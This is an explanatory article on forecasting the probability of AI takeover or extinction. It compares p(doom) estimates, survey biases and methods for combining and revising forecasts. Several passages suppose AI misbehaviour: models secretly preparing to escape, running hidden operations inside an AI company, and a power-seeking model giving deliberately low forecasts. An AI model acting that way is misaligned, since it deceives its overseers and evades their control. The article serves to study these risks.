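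Hubinger's figure and the expert panel's are for different events but can still be compared. Anything that kills everyone also kills more than 10% of people, so Hubinger must give the panel's event a probability of more than 10% by 2036. The panel's median was 2% by 2050. The different definitions cannot explain that gap, so Hubinger and the median panellist disagree about how likely the event is.

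Yudkowsky's best-known forecast is the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It implies a probability close to 1 that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence, but it doesn't include a date or the probability that anyone will build one.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several other figures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, gives 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, Amodei 10% to 25% and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 10% to 20%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

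LeCun agrees that such estimates are guesses but thinks disaster is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His main reason is that AI systems did not evolve and so have no drive to dominate. Kaveh, the physicist who criticised AI 2027, is sceptical because he thinks an AI could not move enough material or prepare a worldwide attack unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from.

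Very high and very low estimates both require great confidence in the argument behind them. If there is a 1% chance that the case for certain doom is mistaken, and the risk would then be 50%, the overall probability is 99.5%, well below Yampolskiy's estimate. Likewise, someone who is 99% sure that AI poses no risk, but would put the risk at 10% if that were wrong, should estimate the overall probability at 0.1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%.

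### Lining up the events

| Who | Date | Event | Condition | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | Human-level AI exists | Two years later | 10% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from any cause | None | 2100 | 1% (median) |
| Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters | 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | No earlier catastrophe | 2100 | 25% |
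| Christiano | April 2023 | AI takeover | None | No date | 22% |
| AI Impacts' respondents | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | No date | 5% (median) |
| Leaders in existential risk and AI safety | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | Rapid progress | 2050 | 5% (median) |
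| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | None | 2036 | Over 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | None | One year later | About 10% |

Only three of these nine rows are about takeover as such, and no two rows match on event, condition and date. None gives the probability of a takeover within days of a superintelligence's arrival, and there appears to be no published number for that event from any survey or well-known forecaster. Even broader conditional estimates are scarce. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the risk into four steps. Its authors know of no one who has elicited expert estimates of any of them, and instead choose values that roughly reproduce well-known totals, such as Kokotajlo's 70%.

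An estimator can still convert a takeover forecast into a forecast of an event that other people have estimated. For example, someone who assumes rapid progress might give a 12% chance of takeover by 2050. If most people die in half of takeovers, as Christiano's 2023 figures imply, their probability of a takeover that meets the expert panel's definition of a catastrophe should be about 6%. Adding perhaps 1% for AI catastrophes without a takeover makes 7%, which is not far from the panel's 5%, whereas the original 12% looked more than twice as high.

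### Why the answers vary so much

How a question is asked can affect the answer more than anything the respondent knows about AI. In research connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, with another. The threshold for a disaster matters too. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), a loss of $100 billion was enough to count, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. This low threshold helps explain why the experts' estimates are so much higher than the other panel's 0.3% by 2030.

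Results also differ when the question is open-ended. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that let researchers name their own concerns, and takes its title from the result. People who don't mention an outcome unprompted can still consider it 5% likely when asked.

People can also make errors when they report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented one result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress had happened, and the institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The institute has also described Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, whereas Axios describes it as the chance of a catastrophic outcome.

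Survey results also depend on who answers. Two of the four groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed had attended conferences that one or both researchers organised. In these groups, 49% and 65% of people replied, and their average probabilities of existential catastrophe were 18% and 24%. The other two groups were members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited AI authors. Of these, 10% and 29% replied, and their averages were 6% and 8%. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk was even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that its median answer before the talks began was about 50%.

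Excluding concerned people would not make a sample neutral, though. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and only 21% of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, according to Intelligibberish. The experts who knew these ideas best were the most worried. The arguments may be convincing, or worried people may be more likely to read them.

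Incentives are harder to correct for because they bias forecasts in both directions. A high figure can make a company's product seem powerful, and a low one can help it avoid regulation. Researchers who work on reducing the risk might lose funding if everyone thought it was tiny. Since nobody knows how large these effects are, examining a forecaster's reasons is better than adjusting the number.

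### Track records

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI development. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd also underestimated progress in mathematics, giving AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027.

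This record is a good reason to distrust superforecasters' timelines, but only a limited reason to raise their estimates of takeover. The expert panel's median estimate for 2050 rose from 2% to 5% when the panel assumed rapid progress, which roughly indicates how much timelines matter. That is a factor of 2.5, whereas the estimates of the concerned and sceptical groups in the earlier project differed by a factor of more than 160. Most of those groups' disagreement was therefore probably about what advanced AI would do and how people would respond.

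Predicting benchmark scores gives forecasters no practice at judging whether an AI would attempt a takeover, how well it could hide, or whether governments would agree to shut it down. Forecasters can also misjudge AI's capabilities but still predict its effects correctly. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now.

No one has ever scored a takeover forecast, and after a takeover there might be no one left who cared about the scores. A year without a takeover is 99% likely according to someone who gives a 1% annual risk and 90% likely according to someone who gives 10%, so it favours the first forecast by a factor of only 1.1. Ten such years in a row would favour it by a factor of only about 2.6.

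AI forecasters have the same problem. They now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) says researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less traditional ones, including conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked four models for the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, and their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. They put the chance within twelve months at 0.01%. That is a thousandth of Christiano's figure for takeover, but the two figures are for different events, and the models answered two months before METR's report. A model that intended to seize power would also have a reason to give a low number.

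### Combining several forecasts

Before combining forecasts, an estimator should convert them to the same event, condition and date. If five people's converted forecasts are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the mean is 23% and the median is 5%.

A third method uses odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. Multiply the *n* forecasters' odds together and take the *n*th root to get the geometric mean:

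*G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9, and their product is about 0.0000012. The fifth root of that product, *G*, is 0.065, so the combined probability, *G*/(1 + *G*), is 6.1%.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five forecasts | 23% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Lowest changes from 0.1% to one in a million | 23% | 5% | 1.6% |
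| Highest changes from 90% to 99% | 25% | 5% | 9.6% |

The mean is the right choice if one of the five people is probably correct and the estimator can't tell which, but it hardly changes when a sceptic becomes a thousand times more sceptical. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five have considered the same evidence and differ mainly through random error. It responds strongly to extreme answers, and a single forecast of exactly zero would reduce the result to zero. The median ignores how extreme the outer forecasts are, which protects it from careless answers but discards information from an outlier who knows something the others don't.

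Because these opinions differ so much, the choice of method can change the answer by a factor of four, so an estimator should choose the method before looking at the results. Forecasters who rely on the same evidence, such as METR's report, should also get less total weight than the same number of independent forecasters.

### Reporting a range and revising it

A reader can compare an estimate with others only if it comes with its event, condition and date. A short statement is enough (the numbers are invented):

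There is about a 6% chance that AI systems will have taken irreversible control by the end of 2030, assuming that no international agreement slows development. Inputs I could defend give results between 1% and 20%. About a tenth of the 6% comes from takeovers completed within a week of a superintelligence's arrival. The estimate depends most on whether the AI would try to take control.

The range shows how much the answer changes with the inputs, and is not a 90% confidence interval. The central figure should be the mean over those inputs, for the reason given earlier, and one significant figure is usually enough. Probabilities below 1% are clearer when written as "1 in 1,000" or "1 in 10,000", because readers tend to treat all tiny percentages as the same.

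The statement should also list the evidence that would change the estimate, and which part each piece would change. AI outperforming experts in many fields besides AI research would bring forward the estimated date of superintelligence. Successful drills in which companies and governments shut down AI systems they depend on would lower *s*. If investigators found a capable model secretly preparing to escape, and no assigned task explained this, *a* should rise. Factories that ran for months without human workers would make a self-sufficient AI seem closer, but would hardly affect the chance of a takeover within a week.

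Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers should shift people's views on extinction from AI. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answer to each question would change their forecasts. On average, the questions that would be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

It helps to work out revisions to an estimate in advance. Cotra predicted that AI agents would soon be able to run a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. Suppose a forecaster who puts the probability of a takeover at 6% sees a 20% chance that such an operation will happen and be discovered within a year, and thinks this is three times as likely in worlds heading for a takeover as in other worlds. If one is discovered, the odds of a takeover triple and the estimate rises to about 16%. If none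 is discovered that year, the estimate must fall to about 3.5%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 6%.
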